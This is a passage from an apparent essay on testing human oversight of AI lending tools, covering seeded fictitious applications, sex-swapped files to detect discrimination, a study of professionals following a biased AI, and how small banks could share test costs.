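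People also behave differently when they know someone is watching, so, as with prediction tests, a bad result is more convincing than a good one. To observe more ordinary behaviour, a bank could add a few invented applicants to the normal queue throughout the year, as airports do with fictional threats. Officers would know such files existed but not when to expect them. If that made them permanently more careful, the test would no longer show how they work without invented files, but applicants would be better off.

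Harms to fundamental rights are harder to test for, because people disagree about which outputs are wrong. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that fairness has several definitions and that a system cannot satisfy them all at once. Some tests, however, don't require knowing the right decision for each applicant. The provider could give two groups of loan officers the same applications and recommendations, but change the applicant's sex in half the files. If officers approved the same applications less often when the applicant was listed as a woman, they would be treating the sexes differently.

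Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues also compared groups in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Some worked with an AI designed to be fair, and others with a generic one that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow their AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The EDPS adds that the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A seeded-error test that included only mistyped incomes would not have revealed this failure to prevent discrimination.

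Other cases have no agreed answer, such as a model that refuses more applicants from a district where incomes are lower. A tester can still check whether officers notice the pattern and report it to someone with the power to decide. This test is weaker because it can't show whether the final decision was right.

Cost is the most practical objection. A large provider could pay for 1,240 hours of officers' time, but a small bank with five loan officers could not run this test. Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that uncertainty about compliance could discourage small firms from using AI. Requiring every bank to repeat the whole experiment would discourage small banks further.

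The provider could instead run the full test once, with officers from several banks, and share the files and results with its customers. A small bank would then check whether its own officers caught errors at a similar rate. For example, five officers could each handle 80 files containing four seeded errors, which takes about two days. If they caught eight of the 20 errors, the 95% interval would run from roughly 18% to 66%, allowing for the same correlation as before. That interval is too wide to compare two designs, but it would exclude the 70% that the provider had reported. The bank would then have good reason to look at its workload, training or treatment of people who override the model.
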